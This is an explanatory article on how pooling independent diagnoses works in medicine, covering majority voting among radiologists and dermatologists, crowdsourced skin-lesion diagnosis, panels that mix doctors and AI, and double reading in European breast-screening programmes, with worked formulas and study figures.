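There is some support for the idea that errors get outvoted. Kurvers and colleagues reported in 2019 that the best readers tended to agree with one another, while the weak readers each made different mistakes. Voting removes scattered mistakes like these. The idea that voting exploits special skills is harder to accept. If only one radiologist in a group of five recognises a certain kind of distortion, the other four outvote that reader under the majority rule. The weighted rule doesn't solve this, because each reader has a single weight for all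 kinds of case. Diversity of skill does help less directly, since people with different strengths make mistakes on different images, which makes their errors less correlated.

Wolf and colleagues also compare voting with existing practice. In the US, one radiologist often reads a mammogram with computer-aided detection, which usually finds more cancers but also raises more false alarms. Many European programmes have two readers, who discuss the cases they disagree on. Wolf and colleagues argue that voting avoids groupthink and saves the time spent on discussion, but they acknowledge that their data do not allow a direct comparison. Working programmes provide better evidence on double reading.

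Because radiologists' time is expensive, Wolf and colleagues propose that two of them read each mammogram separately and that a larger panel vote only if they disagree. If three more readers join the first two and at least three of the five must flag the mammogram, the binomial formula gives a sensitivity of 0.89 and a false-positive rate of 0.23, assuming the readers are independent. Using five readers on every case would give 0.91 and 0.21, so the cheaper scheme is only slightly less accurate.

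How many readings the scheme saves depends on how often two radiologists disagree. Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2021), in *Pooling decisions decreases variation in response bias and accuracy*, found that on 71 of the 155 mammograms in the trimmed set, two randomly chosen radiologists had at least a 40% chance of disagreeing. Two readers would therefore disagree on between 18% and 45% of the set, and the scheme would need about 2.5 to 3.3 readings per woman instead of five. It would probably need fewer in ordinary screening, where more of the mammograms are clearly normal.

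The scheme fails when two readers agree and are both wrong, because the larger panel never sees that mammogram. If readers with average sensitivity made independent errors, both would miss about 6% of cancers. The true figure is probably higher because real readers tend to overlook the same cancers.

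## When readers differ in skill or in readiness to flag

If a panel has one excellent reader and two mediocre ones, a vote may be no better than the excellent reader's answer alone. Wolf's team found that panels of radiologists beat their best member on average, though not necessarily in every group. In 2016 Kurvers and colleagues went back to the mammograms and the skin lesions, with more than 20,000 diagnoses by more than 140 doctors, to find out when a panel beats its best member.

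### The 2016 reanalysis

The researchers again formed virtual groups, and scored each group and each doctor with Youden's index:

$$J = \text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1$$

This equals sensitivity minus the false-positive rate. A perfect reader scores 1. A reader who flags cancers and healthy cases at the same rate, such as one who never flags anything, scores 0. The averages given earlier put a typical radiologist in these data at about 0.43 and a typical dermoscopist using pattern analysis at about 0.66.

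Unlike the percentage of correct answers, the index does not depend on how many of the cases are cancers, but it gives a point of sensitivity the same weight as a point of specificity. Among 1,000 screened women, five of whom have cancer, one more point of sensitivity means detecting 0.05 more cancers on average, and one more point of specificity means about ten fewer unnecessary recalls. The index therefore counts one missed cancer as equal to 199 unnecessary recalls, which few doctors or patients would accept.

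By this measure, a majority vote beat the best member of the group when the members were about equally accurate, but the best member alone did better when their accuracy differed too much. The same pattern appeared when the group instead adopted the diagnosis of its most confident member. According to *Diagnoses*, the Max Planck Society's press release on the study, the researchers want hospitals to treat accuracy as a key criterion when they form groups, for example to read mammograms twice.

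A majority vote of three readers differs from the best reader's answer only when the other two both disagree with that reader, so the vote is more accurate only if those two are usually right in such cases. Suppose that errors are independent and that each reader is right equally often on cancers and on healthy cases. If the two weaker readers are each right 70% of the time, the odds that their shared answer is right are (0.7/0.3)², or 5.4 to 1. The vote is therefore more accurate than a best reader who is right 80% of the time (odds of 4 to 1) and less accurate than one who is right 90% of the time (9 to 1). The vote and the best reader are equally accurate when the best reader is right about 84% of the time.

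The table shows three imaginary panels under the same assumptions. The last column is the average gap in Youden's index between two members of the panel.

| Share of cases each member gets right | Best member alone | Majority of three | Average gap in *J* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 | 0.800 | 0.896 | 0 |
| 0.90, 0.70, 0.70 | 0.900 | 0.868 | 0.27 |
| 0.90, 0.90, 0.60 | 0.900 | 0.918 | 0.40 |

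The third panel has the widest spread in accuracy and still beats its best member. When two readers are equally strong and all three make independent errors, adding a weaker third helps as long as that reader does better than chance, because the third vote matters only when the strong readers disagree. A panel of three does worse than its best member when that member is far more accurate than both others. "Similar accuracy" is therefore a rough guide, and an organiser who knows the individual scores can do better by calculating the majority vote's accuracy for that panel.

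### A number for the gap, from spine images

In *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs*, Kurvers, de Zoete and colleagues (2018) repeated the comparison on images of the lower back and measured how large a gap is too large. They used two older sets of readings. In the first, 13 chiropractors and radiologists each judged 300 X-rays, 50 of which showed a serious condition such as a fracture, infection or tumour. In the second, 14 readers judged MRI images in three sets of 100, with four or five readers per set.

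Pooling again improved on the average reader. The researchers drew 250 groups of three, five, seven and nine readers from the X-ray set, and every group had a higher Youden's index than its average member. Most of the gain came in going from one reader to three. Specificity improved at every group size, but the improvement in sensitivity was not statistically significant until groups had seven members. On the magnetic resonance images, all 24 possible groups of three beat their average member.

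To compare the majority vote with the best reader in each group of three, the team used a random 70% of the images to identify that reader and measure the average gap in Youden's index. It then compared the reader with the vote on the remaining 30%, so that a lucky score on the first set would not inflate the best reader's result. The vote did better when the average gap was below 0.17, and the best reader did better when it was above. On the X-rays, the vote's advantage in Youden's index fell by about 0.08 for each 0.1 increase in the gap. On the magnetic resonance images it fell by about 0.16, but that estimate rests on only 24 overlapping groups.

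The figure of 0.17 is surprisingly close to what theory predicts. If two equal readers are each right between 65% and 80% of the time and a third is better, a binomial calculation puts the break-even gap between 0.17 and 0.20. Part of the agreement may be coincidence, since real readers' errors overlap and real groups do not always consist of one better reader and two equal ones. The figure also comes from groups of three reading spine images, so the crossover may differ for moles or mammograms.

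In the spine study, the reference standard came from experts who looked at the same magnetic resonance images as the readers, a weakness that the cancer studies mostly avoid. Two experts judged each image, and a third decided if they disagreed. If a feature misled everyone, the wrong answer would count as correct. The experts disagreed on only six images, and leaving those out made little difference, but experts who agree can still share a mistake. Serious findings were also much more common in the study than in ordinary practice.

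### Equal skill, different cut-offs

Two readers can be equally good at telling cancer from healthy tissue and still give different answers, because one needs more evidence than the other before flagging. Psychologists call this difference response bias. In the bell-curve model, they measure it by the criterion

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(\text{sensitivity}) + z(\text{false-positive rate})\right]$$

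where *z* converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve. A positive *c* means that the reader is reluctant to flag, and a negative *c* that the reader flags freely. The three readers below have the same underlying ability but different cut-offs. Their panel's rates assume independent errors.

| Reader | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Youden's index | Criterion *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
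| Reluctant | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 | +0.51 |
| Neutral | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.56 | 0 |
| Eager | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.50 | −0.51 |
| Majority of the three | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.74 | 0 |

A panel of three neutral readers would find 0.88 of the cancers with a false-alarm rate of 0.12, hardly better than this mixed panel. Differences in readiness to flag therefore harm a panel much less than differences in skill, provided that the cut-offs lie on both sides of a sensible middle. The eager reader alone still finds slightly more cancers than the mixed panel, and the reluctant reader alone raises fewer false alarms, so a clinic that cared about only one of these rates could do better with a single reader.

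### A patient who cannot choose the reader

Patients rarely know who will read their images or how often that person misses a cancer, so the spread in sensitivity between readers matters to them as well as the average. In 2021 Kurvers and colleagues measured this spread in the mammogram data and in the first skin set. They drew two different readers at a time, took the difference between their sensitivities, and repeated this 1,000 times. They then did the same with two non-overlapping groups of three, five, seven or nine readers, each group deciding by majority vote.

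Two randomly chosen radiologists differed in sensitivity by 0.13 on average, and so did two dermatologists. If two radiologists read the mammograms of the same hundred women with cancer, the better one would catch 13 more on average. Two panels of five differed by 0.06, which is 52% less for mammograms and 54% less for skin lesions. Specificity and the criterion became more uniform too. The study also covered fingerprint examiners, who differed by 0.17 individually and by 0.10 in groups of five.

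Some of the original 0.13 difference between two radiologists is probably luck, so the lasting difference is likely to be smaller. Each set contained only 27 cancers, and two equally skilled readers with independent errors would differ by 0.08 or 0.09 on so few cases. But pooling reduces both the lucky part and the lasting part, and the reductions are close to the 55% that one would get by simply averaging five readers' rates.

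The effect also shows up for individual patients. Suppose 30% of the radiologists in a large pool would flag a particular mammogram. Two radiologists picked at random disagree about it 42% of the time, two panels of five 27% of the time, and two panels of nine 18%. With larger panels, a woman's result depends less on which radiologists are on duty. Kurvers and colleagues compare this to equality before the law, which suffers when the verdict depends on which judge hears the case.

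But if the woman in this example has cancer, a single radiologist catches it 30% of the time and a panel of five only 16% of the time. Kurvers and colleagues point out that pooling makes decisions more consistent even when it makes them less accurate, which could increase people's trust in a wrong answer. They also describe a pool in which nearly all the readers are too quick to see disease. A healthy patient seen by a single reader from that pool has some chance of getting one of the few who would clear her, but a majority vote mostly removes that chance.

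For the mammograms, the average criterion for flagging stayed the same as groups grew, but criteria varied less from group to group. Majority voting therefore moved groups towards the radiologists' average criterion, whether or not it was a good one.

### Agreement with others as a sign of accuracy

Choosing a panel of similar readers, or judging when one reader should decide alone, requires knowing how accurate each reader is. Clinics often lack records of this, and reputation and seniority are doubtful substitutes. Blanchard, Herzog and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Intelligence Increases Diagnostic Accuracy in a General Practice Setting*, found that years of experience did not reliably predict how accurately general practitioners diagnosed written cases.

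In 2019 Kurvers and colleagues proposed a way to rank readers without knowing any of the right answers, which is to see how often each one agrees with the others. On a yes-or-no question, two people agree if both are right or both are wrong. If reader *i* is right with probability *p*ᵢ, a comparison reader is right with probability *p*, and their errors are independent, the expected agreement *S*ᵢ and the difference between readers *j* and *i* are

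$$E(S_i) = p_i\,p + (1-p_i)(1-p)$$

$$E(S_j) - E(S_i) = (p_j - p_i)(2p - 1)$$

The last factor is positive when *p* is above one half, so the more accurate reader then agrees more often with the comparison reader. If the comparison reader is right 80% of the time, a reader who is right 90% of the time agrees with them on 74% of cases, and one who is right 70% of the time agrees on 62%. If *p* is below one half, the less accurate reader agrees more often. Nobody knows *p* for a single colleague, so the method uses a reader's average agreement with everyone else in the pool. The same algebra then applies, provided the others are right more than half the time on average.

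The data support this. The rank correlation between a reader's average agreement and accuracy was 0.56 for the 101 radiologists and 0.83 for the 40 dermatologists, where 1 would mean that both measures put the readers in the same order. It was 0.84 both for people forecasting political events and for people guessing which of two cities is larger. For the medical readers, accuracy was the average of sensitivity and specificity, which ranks people in the same order as Youden's index. About 20 to 30 decisions per person were enough to separate the strong readers from the weak. In simulations, the relationship weakened when readers' errors were correlated, but it almost always remained.

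The method also worked for choosing whole groups. Among randomly drawn groups of three, those whose members agreed more with one another made better majority decisions, mainly because their members were individually more accurate. The usual advice to look for people who make different mistakes would still apply among readers known to be equally accurate, because extra agreement among them can only come from making mistakes on the same cases.

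The derivation gives each reader a single accuracy, a simplification that Kurvers and colleagues acknowledge. This matters when cancers are scarce, because agreement is then mostly about healthy cases. At the pool's average rates, about 59% of readings in the mammogram set would be "do not recall", so a radiologist who never recalled anyone would agree with colleagues 59% of the time. Two average radiologists with independent errors would agree only 57% of the time. Real radiologists' errors overlap, so they agree more often than that, and the one who never recalled anyone would probably not have the highest agreement. Still, the measure favours readers who are reluctant to recall, and favours them more the rarer the disease is. This may be one reason the correlation was weaker for mammograms than for skin lesions.

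Ranking readers by agreement has a second problem, which appears when the same formula is applied to cancers alone. If the pool as a whole flags fewer than half of the cancers, a reader who spots more of them agrees with colleagues less often on those cases. In all four data sets, Kurvers and colleagues found that agreement predicted accuracy only on cases that most people judged correctly. On the other cases, ranking by agreement does not help find the readers who see what the majority misses.

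## Panels of less expert readers on skin images

Experienced dermatologists are scarce and expensive, so it would help if larger groups of less experienced people could reach the same diagnoses by voting. Rinner, Kittler and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Analysis of Collective Human Intelligence for Diagnosis of Pigmented Skin Lesions*, using DermaChallenge, an online training game from the Medical University of Vienna. The 1,245 players rated dermoscopic images in rounds of 30, with at most 25 seconds per image, and could compare scores on a leaderboard. The analysis covers the 4,216 images that received at least eight ratings.

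The players chose among seven diagnoses: melanoma, basal cell carcinoma, a group of very early carcinomas and precancerous patches, ordinary moles, and three other benign kinds. A blind guess was therefore right one time in seven, rather than one in two as with a yes-or-no question, and a player who correctly suspected cancer but named the wrong kind scored nothing.

Rinner and colleagues formed virtual groups from these ratings and took the diagnosis with the most votes as each group's answer (the *plurality rule*). With seven options, the winner may have far fewer than half of the votes. A large crowd is right when the correct diagnosis gets more votes than any single wrong one. If 40% of the crowd choose the correct diagnosis, the crowd is right when the rest are spread evenly over the other six, but wrong when 45% choose the same look-alike.

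### Eight votes against one expert

Rinner and colleagues counted as experts only the 37 players who said they had more than ten years' experience with dermoscopy. The other 1,208 players were "non-experts", who ranged from beginners to people who had used a dermatoscope regularly for over five years. Most of them were probably doctors, since 44% of the 2,497 people who registered for the game were board-certified dermatologists, 26% were dermatology residents and 17% were general practitioners. The experts gave only 4,762 ratings on 2,609 images, fewer than two per image on average, so the researchers could not form expert groups.

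The last two columns of the table count any malignant diagnosis as correct for any malignant lesion.

| Who decides | Right diagnosis out of seven | Sensitivity for malignant lesions | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One non-expert | 58.6% | 73.1% | 22.6% |
| Four non-experts | 64.9% | 74.6% | 22.0% |
| Eight non-experts | 68.5% | 76.9% | 19.9% |
| One expert | 68.4% | 74.0% | 14.2% |

A panel of eight non-experts named the lesion correctly as often as one expert did, but was worse overall at judging whether a lesion was malignant. The panel found slightly more of the malignant lesions than the expert, but raised about 20 false alarms per 100 benign lesions, compared with the expert's 14. Youden's index was 0.51 for one non-expert, 0.57 for eight and 0.60 for one expert.

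The gain from pooling was also far smaller than independent errors would allow. If seven readers each had the average non-expert's sensitivity and false-positive rate and made independent errors, their majority vote would have a sensitivity of 0.91 and a false-positive rate of 0.05. This comparison is rough, because the players voted on specific diagnoses and the computer could draw the same person's rating twice. But the gap is wide enough to suggest that the players mostly misjudged the same images.

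The number of non-expert votes needed to outperform a single expert varied with the disease. Three non-experts together recognised more melanomas and vascular lesions than one expert, but it took five for basal cell carcinoma and seven for benign keratoses, which are common harmless growths. Rinner and colleagues give no such group size for ordinary moles, and experts who are better at recognising moles would also raise fewer false alarms. Part of the experts' advantage on moles may come from the reference standard. In each round, expert consensus supplied the "true" label for three of the nine moles, which may favour players who judge as experts do.

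### Fast and slow answers

Rinner and colleagues also divided the answers by confidence, which they judged from answering time rather than by asking players. An answer counted as low-confidence if the player took longer than their own average, and as high-confidence otherwise. Non-experts took seven seconds on average for their slow answers and just under three for their fast ones.

| Non-experts' answers | One reader | Four readers | Eight readers |
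|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (low confidence) | 51.9% | 56.0% | 59.3% |
| Fast (high confidence) | 61.4% | 65.9% | 68.4% |
| All | 58.6% | 64.9% | 68.5% |

Pooling eight votes raised accuracy by about seven percentage points for both slow and fast answers, so slow answers still carried useful information. But eight slow readers together did only about as well as one ordinary non-expert. Rinner and colleagues suggest leaving slow answers out of remote diagnosis services, but their figures give little support for this. Groups of eight did equally well with and without slow answers, and groups of four lost less than a percentage point by including them.

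The table groups answers by how long they took, so it doesn't show whether voting helps as much on hard images as on easy ones. The same image can draw a quick answer from one player and a slow one from another, and a player may hesitate over an easy image, for example because they have never seen that kind of lesion. Slow answers are probably linked to difficulty to some extent, because a group of eight slow answers requires an image over which at least eight people hesitated. But 59.3% is an average, and it could be the same whether voting helped a little on every image or helped a lot on many images and made the crowd's answer worse on others.

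### Medical students on a phone app

Centaur Labs, which sells labels for medical images, tested a less qualified crowd through its app, DiagnosUs. Duhaime, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Nonexpert crowds outperform expert individuals in diagnostic accuracy*, collected 144,383 opinions in two weeks. The task again had seven diagnoses. The plurality vote was right on 78.1% of the images. In an earlier study of the same image collection, individual dermatologists with at least ten years' experience averaged 74.7%.

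Hasan, Duhaime and Trueblood (2024), in *Boosting wisdom of the crowd for medical image annotation*, reanalysed these votes, which came from 315 people in 47 countries. More than half were medical students, and 65% had no experience in dermatology. Three quarters of the images they saw were training images, each followed by the right answer, and the rest were test images without feedback. The best performers on the training images won daily prizes of $1 to $40. Each of the 1,511 test images received about 24 votes.

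A single randomly chosen vote was right on 56.9% of the test images. Pooling eight votes raised accuracy to 74.9%, about the same as the dermatologists' average, and pooling all the votes raised it to 78.2%.

Three things make the comparison with dermatologists less impressive. The dermatologists took part in a different study, so nobody compared them with the crowd under the same conditions. The crowd had also practised, with feedback, on images from the same collection as the test. And 60% of the test images were ordinary moles, so a person who answered "mole" every time would have been right more often than a single member of the crowd. For this reason Hasan and colleagues also report *balanced accuracy*, the share of lesions of each kind that the crowd recognises, averaged over the seven diagnoses. Someone who always answers "mole" scores one in seven on this measure.

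Centaur's crowd also relied heavily on a minority of its members. Sixty people, about a fifth of the total, supplied 77% of the answers, and one person supplied 9.5%. The people who answered most were more accurate. The average member was right on 42.7% of the test images, but 58.1% of all answers were right.

### Choosing and weighting the raters

Hasan and colleagues could score every rater on the training images, so they tested whether those scores helped to choose or weight the votes on the test images.

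| Whose votes count on each image | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One rater at random | 56.9% | 53.9% |
| Eight raters at random | 74.9% | 73.7% |
| All raters, about 24 | 78.2% | 78.2% |
| The one rater with the best training score | 78.0% | 69.0% |
| All raters, weighted by training score | 79.6% | 79.9% |

One well-chosen rater was thus about as accurate as all 24 together, though noticeably worse on the rarer diagnoses. Selecting the best seven raters for each image gave 80.3% accuracy. Selecting the best eleven gave a balanced accuracy of 79.6%, the highest for selection alone.

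The researchers then tried to use features of the task. Some lesions are easy to confuse (the crowd mistook 14% of the moles in the training set for melanomas, but only 4% for precancerous patches), and some are much more common than others. In the fullest version of their method, the crowd chooses the diagnosis *T* that maximises

$$\sum_{j} \log P(d_j \mid T) + \log \pi_T$$

where *d*ⱼ is rater *j*'s answer, P(*d*ⱼ | *T*) is how often that rater gives this answer when the truth is *T*, estimated from the training images, and π_T is how common *T* is. A "melanoma" vote from someone who often calls moles melanomas therefore counts for less. The formula multiplies the raters' probabilities together (by adding their logarithms), and this is correct only if their errors are independent.

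The refinements improved little on a plain vote. Taking account of how common each diagnosis is raised accuracy slightly but tended to lower balanced accuracy, because it favours common diagnoses. Using the whole crowd's typical confusions instead of each rater's own was no better than a plain vote. The best combinations of choosing and weighting improved accuracy by three to four points over a plain vote, a smaller gain than eight votes gave over one.

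Hasan and colleagues put the cost at about 1.2 cents per answer, or ten cents for eight votes on an image. This understates the cost of labelling new images, because three quarters of the answers were on training images whose diagnosis was already known. Dividing the $1,750 in prizes by the 35,703 answers on test images gives about 4.9 cents per answer, or 39 cents for eight votes. That is still very cheap, but it leaves out the cost of running the app.

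Two other studies gave crowds different tasks on skin images. Kentley and colleagues (2023), in *Agreement Between Experts and an Untrained Crowd for Identifying Dermoscopic Features*, asked DiagnosUs users to mark whether structures such as dots, lines or vessels were present in 248 images, and found them about as reliable as experts. But the experts were a weak standard of comparison, because they agreed so poorly on 31 detailed features that the researchers merged these into six broad ones. McNeil and colleagues (2023) had non-experts outline areas of skin affected by graft-versus-host disease, a complication of transplants. Relying on the five most reliable raters worked best, which fits Hasan's results on selection. The raters' level of agreement on an image did not help predict whether their combined outline was right.

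### Against a neural network

Rinner and colleagues wrote that a computer algorithm could replace one or more members of a panel. Other researchers have compared pooled human diagnoses with neural networks, programs that learn to classify images from many labelled examples.

In *Collective human intelligence outperforms artificial intelligence in a skin lesion classification task* (Winkler, Sies and colleagues, 2021), 120 German dermatologists judged 30 cases with handheld voting devices. Their majority vote on whether a lesion was malignant was right in 80.0% of cases, compared with 75.7% for the average dermatologist and 70.0% for a commercial neural network. The vote also had higher sensitivity and specificity than either. Winkler and colleagues report the difference between the vote and the network as highly significant, but it amounts to three cases (24 correct versus 21), too few to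 show that dermatologists would also do better on other patients. The confidence intervals for the vote (63% to 91%) and the network (52% to 83%) overlap widely.

A much larger French-led study by Anriot and colleagues, published in *JAMA Dermatology* in 2026, gave a different result. According to The ASCO Post's *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis*, 652 physicians worked on 1,117 cases that deliberately included rare and difficult lesions. The study compared methods by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a random malignant lesion gets a higher suspicion score than a random benign one. The physicians' consensus had an AUC of 0.78, and the best AI model, PanDerm, had an AUC of 0.91.

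However, physicians with more than ten years' experience were right 74.2% of the time when choosing among nine diagnoses, compared with 72.2% for PanDerm. They also missed the fewest malignant lesions. Dermatology Times' *Real-World Study Finds Experienced Dermatologists Outperform AI in Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (2026) reports that the readers were mostly French and that few of the patients had darker skin.

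The Centaur crowd had an AUC of 0.928 on its own images, far above the 0.78 of these physicians. Medical students are unlikely to be better than physicians at recognising cancer, so the gap is probably due to easier images and the crowd's practice on them. A crowd's score on one collection of images is a poor predictor of its score on another.

### Panels of people and machines

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, studied a simple mixed panel. A doctor and a machine judge the image separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, another doctor decides. This gives the same result as a majority vote of two doctors and a machine, but the other doctor is needed only for disagreements. If each doctor is right with probability *p*_H, the machine with probability *p*_M, and errors are independent, the panel's accuracy is

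$$p_H p_M + p_H^2(1-p_M) + (1-p_H)\,p_M\,p_H$$

If doctors are right 75% of the time and a machine is right 85% of the time, a mixed panel is right 88% of the time and needs an average of 1.33 human readings per case. Three doctors who call on the third only to break a tie are right 84% of the time and need 2.38 readings. The mixed panel is more accurate than the machine alone as long as the machine is right less than 90% of the time.

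Berger and colleagues tested the method on six data sets, including two sets of 100 skin images, one judged by 157 dermatologists and the other by 145. On the dermoscopic images, the mixed panel was 10.4 percentage points more accurate than a majority of three dermatologists. It beat majorities of 15 people in all six data sets. Accuracy is a crude measure for the skin images because only 20 of each 100 were melanomas. But the machine's cut-off could also be set so that the panel had higher sensitivity and a lower false-positive rate than the human majority.

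However, the machine alone was more accurate than the mixed panel in all six data sets. In five of them, people's answers resembled one another's more than they resembled the machine's, so a tie-breaking doctor often repeated the first doctor's mistake. Berger and colleagues argue for keeping people in the process because of accountability, public trust and the chance that the machine fails unexpectedly. Their accuracy figures don't measure any of these.

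A more common arrangement is to show the machine's answer to a doctor, who then decides. In Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), *Beyond AI advice*, the mixed panel was more accurate than this arrangement in all ten data sets, two of them on skin cancer, by 0.2 to 6.6 points. When people disagreed with a machine that was right, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time, whereas a tie-breaker who had not seen its answer agreed with it in 71% of such cases. But tie-breakers rejected the machine's wrong answers only 47% of the time, against 80% for people receiving advice. The panel was still more accurate overall because the machines were right in 77% of all cases.

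An earlier study in *Nature Medicine* found that combining crowd votes with AI predictions gave the highest accuracy on skin lesions, according to Monika Janda of the University of Queensland in Create Digital. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* reports a similar advantage for panels that combine physicians and language models to diagnose from written case descriptions.

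### How far numbers can replace expertise

In both the Vienna and the Centaur data, about eight less expert readers matched one experienced dermatologist working alone at choosing among seven common diagnoses. Experts also improve by voting, as the pooled dermoscopists did, but neither study compared the crowd with a panel of experts.

Eight votes may also be too few for harder images. Pooling them raised the accuracy of Rinner's non-experts by about ten points, just enough to close the gap with the experts. In the French-led study, physicians with less than a year's experience were 15 points less accurate than those with more than ten years' (59.1% against 74.2%). If voting added ten points there too, the beginners would still be about five points behind. More votes cannot help on images where most beginners choose the same wrong diagnosis.

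When experts are scarce, Berger and colleagues suggest using them as tie-breakers. Across the five data sets that allowed the comparison, the least accurate third of people did 17 points better in a mixed panel with a highly accurate tie-breaker than with AI advice alone. When the tie-breaker was as weak as they were, they did about one point worse than with the advice alone.

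## Two readers in working breast-screening programmes

Breast screening already routinely uses another reader to break ties. Many programmes in Europe, Australia and New Zealand use *double reading*, in which two people judge every mammogram. Their records, unlike data from virtual groups, cover ordinary mammograms, nearly all of them normal, and decisions that had consequences for the women concerned.

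### What to do when two readers disagree

The simplest rule is to recall a woman if either reader flags her mammogram. If the readers flag a given kind of case at rates *r*₁ and *r*₂ and make independent errors, the pair flags it at the rate

$$r_1 + r_2 - r_1 r_2$$

When a flag from either reader is enough, the pair's combined flag rate is never lower than either reader's own rate, so sensitivity and false positives rise together, as they did under the any-flag rule for three readers. The table shows the results of four rules for readers who each have a sensitivity of 0.80 and a false-positive rate of 0.20.

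| Rule | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Readings per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall if either reader flags | 0.96 | 0.36 | 2 |
| Recall only if both flag | 0.64 | 0.04 | 2 |
| Toss a coin when they disagree | 0.80 | 0.20 | 2 |
| Ask a third reader when they disagree | 0.90 | 0.10 | 2.32 |

The coin toss gives the same rates as one reader alone, so two equally good readers who answer only yes or no cannot improve both rates under any rule. Improving both requires more information, for example from a third reader or a discussion of the image.

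Gommers, Abbey and colleagues (2024) describe the procedures in Sweden, England and Norway in *Modeling Radiologists’ Assessments to Explore Pairing Strategies for Optimized Double Reading*. If both readers clear a mammogram, the woman returns to routine screening. If they disagree, a third reader decides (*arbitration*) or several readers discuss the case (*consensus*). Swedish and Norwegian readers also discuss cases that both readers flagged, while English centres usually recall those women immediately.

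### What the second reader adds

Beam, Sullivan and Layde (1996), in *Effect of human variability on independent double reading in screening mammography*, estimated the effect of the either-reader rule in the United States. They formed 131 pairs from a national sample of radiologists and compared each radiologist's own rates with the pair's. On average, pairing raised a radiologist's sensitivity by 8% to 14% and the false-positive rate by 4% to 10%. Some radiologists detected many more cancers with few extra false alarms, and others the reverse. A more experienced partner did not always help. The readings probably came from a survey by the same researchers rather than from daily practice. In that survey, *Variability in the interpretation of screening mammograms by US radiologists* (1996), 108 radiologists all read the same 79 mammograms.

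In *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, Duijm, Louwman and colleagues (2009) studied 106,093 mammograms from daily screening practice at two Dutch units between 2003 and 2006. Two radiographers, the staff who take the images, read each mammogram first. Two of eight radiologists then read it without knowing the radiographers' opinion. Duijm and colleagues traced cancers for two years afterwards, including *interval cancers*, those diagnosed between a normal screening result and the next screening. Some of the counts below are calculated from the published rates.

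| Who reads, and whom they refer | Women referred | Cancers found | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 1,315 | 492 | 63.9% |
| Two radiologists, after discussing disagreements | 1,448 | 528 | 68.6% |
| Two radiologists, anyone whom either flags | 1,473 | 530 | 68.8% |
| Two radiologists, who later review the radiographers' flags | 1,570 | 564 | 73.2% |
| One radiologist and two radiographers, anyone flagged | about 2,080 | 579 | 75.2% |
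| Two radiologists and two radiographers, anyone flagged | 2,161 | 592 | 76.9% |

The second radiologist found 36 more cancers and added 133 referrals, or one more cancer per about 3,000 extra readings. Discussion made little difference, since referring every woman whom either radiologist flagged would have added only 25 referrals and found two more cancers. The second radiologist could see the first one's opinion but tried not to look at it before deciding, which may have kept disagreements rare.

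The choice of second reader also mattered. Radiologists reading alone had sensitivities from 51.5% to 75.0%. Two breast specialists found 25 of the 37 cancers that only the second reader spotted.

Pooled evidence shows a similar gain in cancers detected, but the effect on false alarms is unclear. The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* (2019) compared single reading with double reading followed by consensus or arbitration. Across three studies, double reading raised sensitivity from 0.75 to 0.83 and specificity from 0.95 to 0.96, which would mean fewer false alarms. But a partly different group of four studies found 443 more false positives per 100,000 mammograms, with a margin of error that included no change. The guideline panel noted that recalls and false positives increased when both readers were highly experienced, and that double reading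 brought more benefit when they were not.

The panel also estimated that double reading finds 37 more cancers per 100,000 mammograms and results in 48 fewer interval cancers. Finding one extra cancer therefore takes about 2,700 second readings, or 25 to 36 hours at the 33 to 48 seconds per reading that the panel quotes, excluding discussion. The panel recommended double reading only conditionally, partly because just one of its studies used digital mammography, which has replaced film in most European programmes.

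### How much two readers overlap

Gommers and colleagues used screening records to estimate how often two radiologists make the same mistake. They had 936,621 examinations from Sweden, 435,281 from England and 1,820,053 from Norway. In their model, the probability that reader *j* flags case *k* is

$$\frac{e^{\,r_j + C_k}}{1 + e^{\,r_j + C_k}}$$

where *r*ⱼ measures how readily the reader flags and *C*ₖ how suspicious the case looks to every reader. The values of *C*ₖ follow a bell curve, and the researchers fitted the model separately to cancers and to healthy cases. The wider the bell curve, the more often two readers flag the same women.

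One reader's results are not enough to estimate that width. A radiologist who flags 5% of healthy women might have a 5% chance of flagging each of them, or might always flag the same one in twenty and never the others. If a second reader has the same chance of flagging each woman, the two will disagree on 9.5% of healthy women in the first case and on none in the second. Gommers and colleagues therefore fitted the model to the disagreements between real pairs as well as to each reader's rates.

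They then simulated 1.46 million examinations per country with randomly paired readers. The "independent" columns are a calculation from the single-reader rates.

| Programme | Sensitivity: one reader | Either of two | Either of two, if independent | False positives: one reader | Either of two | Either of two, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 60.5% | 68.0% | 84.4% | 3.5% | 4.7% | 6.9% |
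| England | 78.7% | 85.4% | 95.5% | 4.2% | 5.8% | 8.2% |
| Norway | 69.5% | 80.7% | 90.7% | 5.1% | 8.3% | 9.9% |

A second reader thus added between a third and a half of the sensitivity that would be gained if the two readers' errors were independent. Some of the overlap in errors may come from second readers following the first reader's opinion rather than from the images. Some second readers knew that opinion, but the researchers had no record of which ones. The estimates are less certain for cancers than for healthy women, because each pair of readers saw few cancers. The correlation between the model's disagreement rates and the real ones was 0.53 to 0.73 for cancers and 0.71 to 0.92 for healthy women.

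The either-flag figures count all the women whose mammograms need a further look, only some of whom are called back to hospital. In the real Swedish records, pairs flagged about 50 of every 1,000 healthy women, but the programme recalled only about 18 women per 1,000, including three with cancer. Consensus meetings therefore cleared about 70% of the healthy women whom either reader had flagged. The same rough calculation gives about 70% for Norway and 40% for England, where most centres discuss only disagreements.

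### Does it matter who reads with whom?

If readers differ in skill and in readiness to flag, some pairings might work better than others. In a test-set experiment, 16 radiologists read three sets of cases, and the researchers calculated the expected performance of every possible way of pairing them. Compared with single reading, random pairings improved sensitivity, specificity and the share of correct answers by 0.05 to 0.08. The 20 best pairing schemes gained 0.07 to 0.10, about 0.02 more than random pairing, and the 20 worst gained 0.03 to 0.06.

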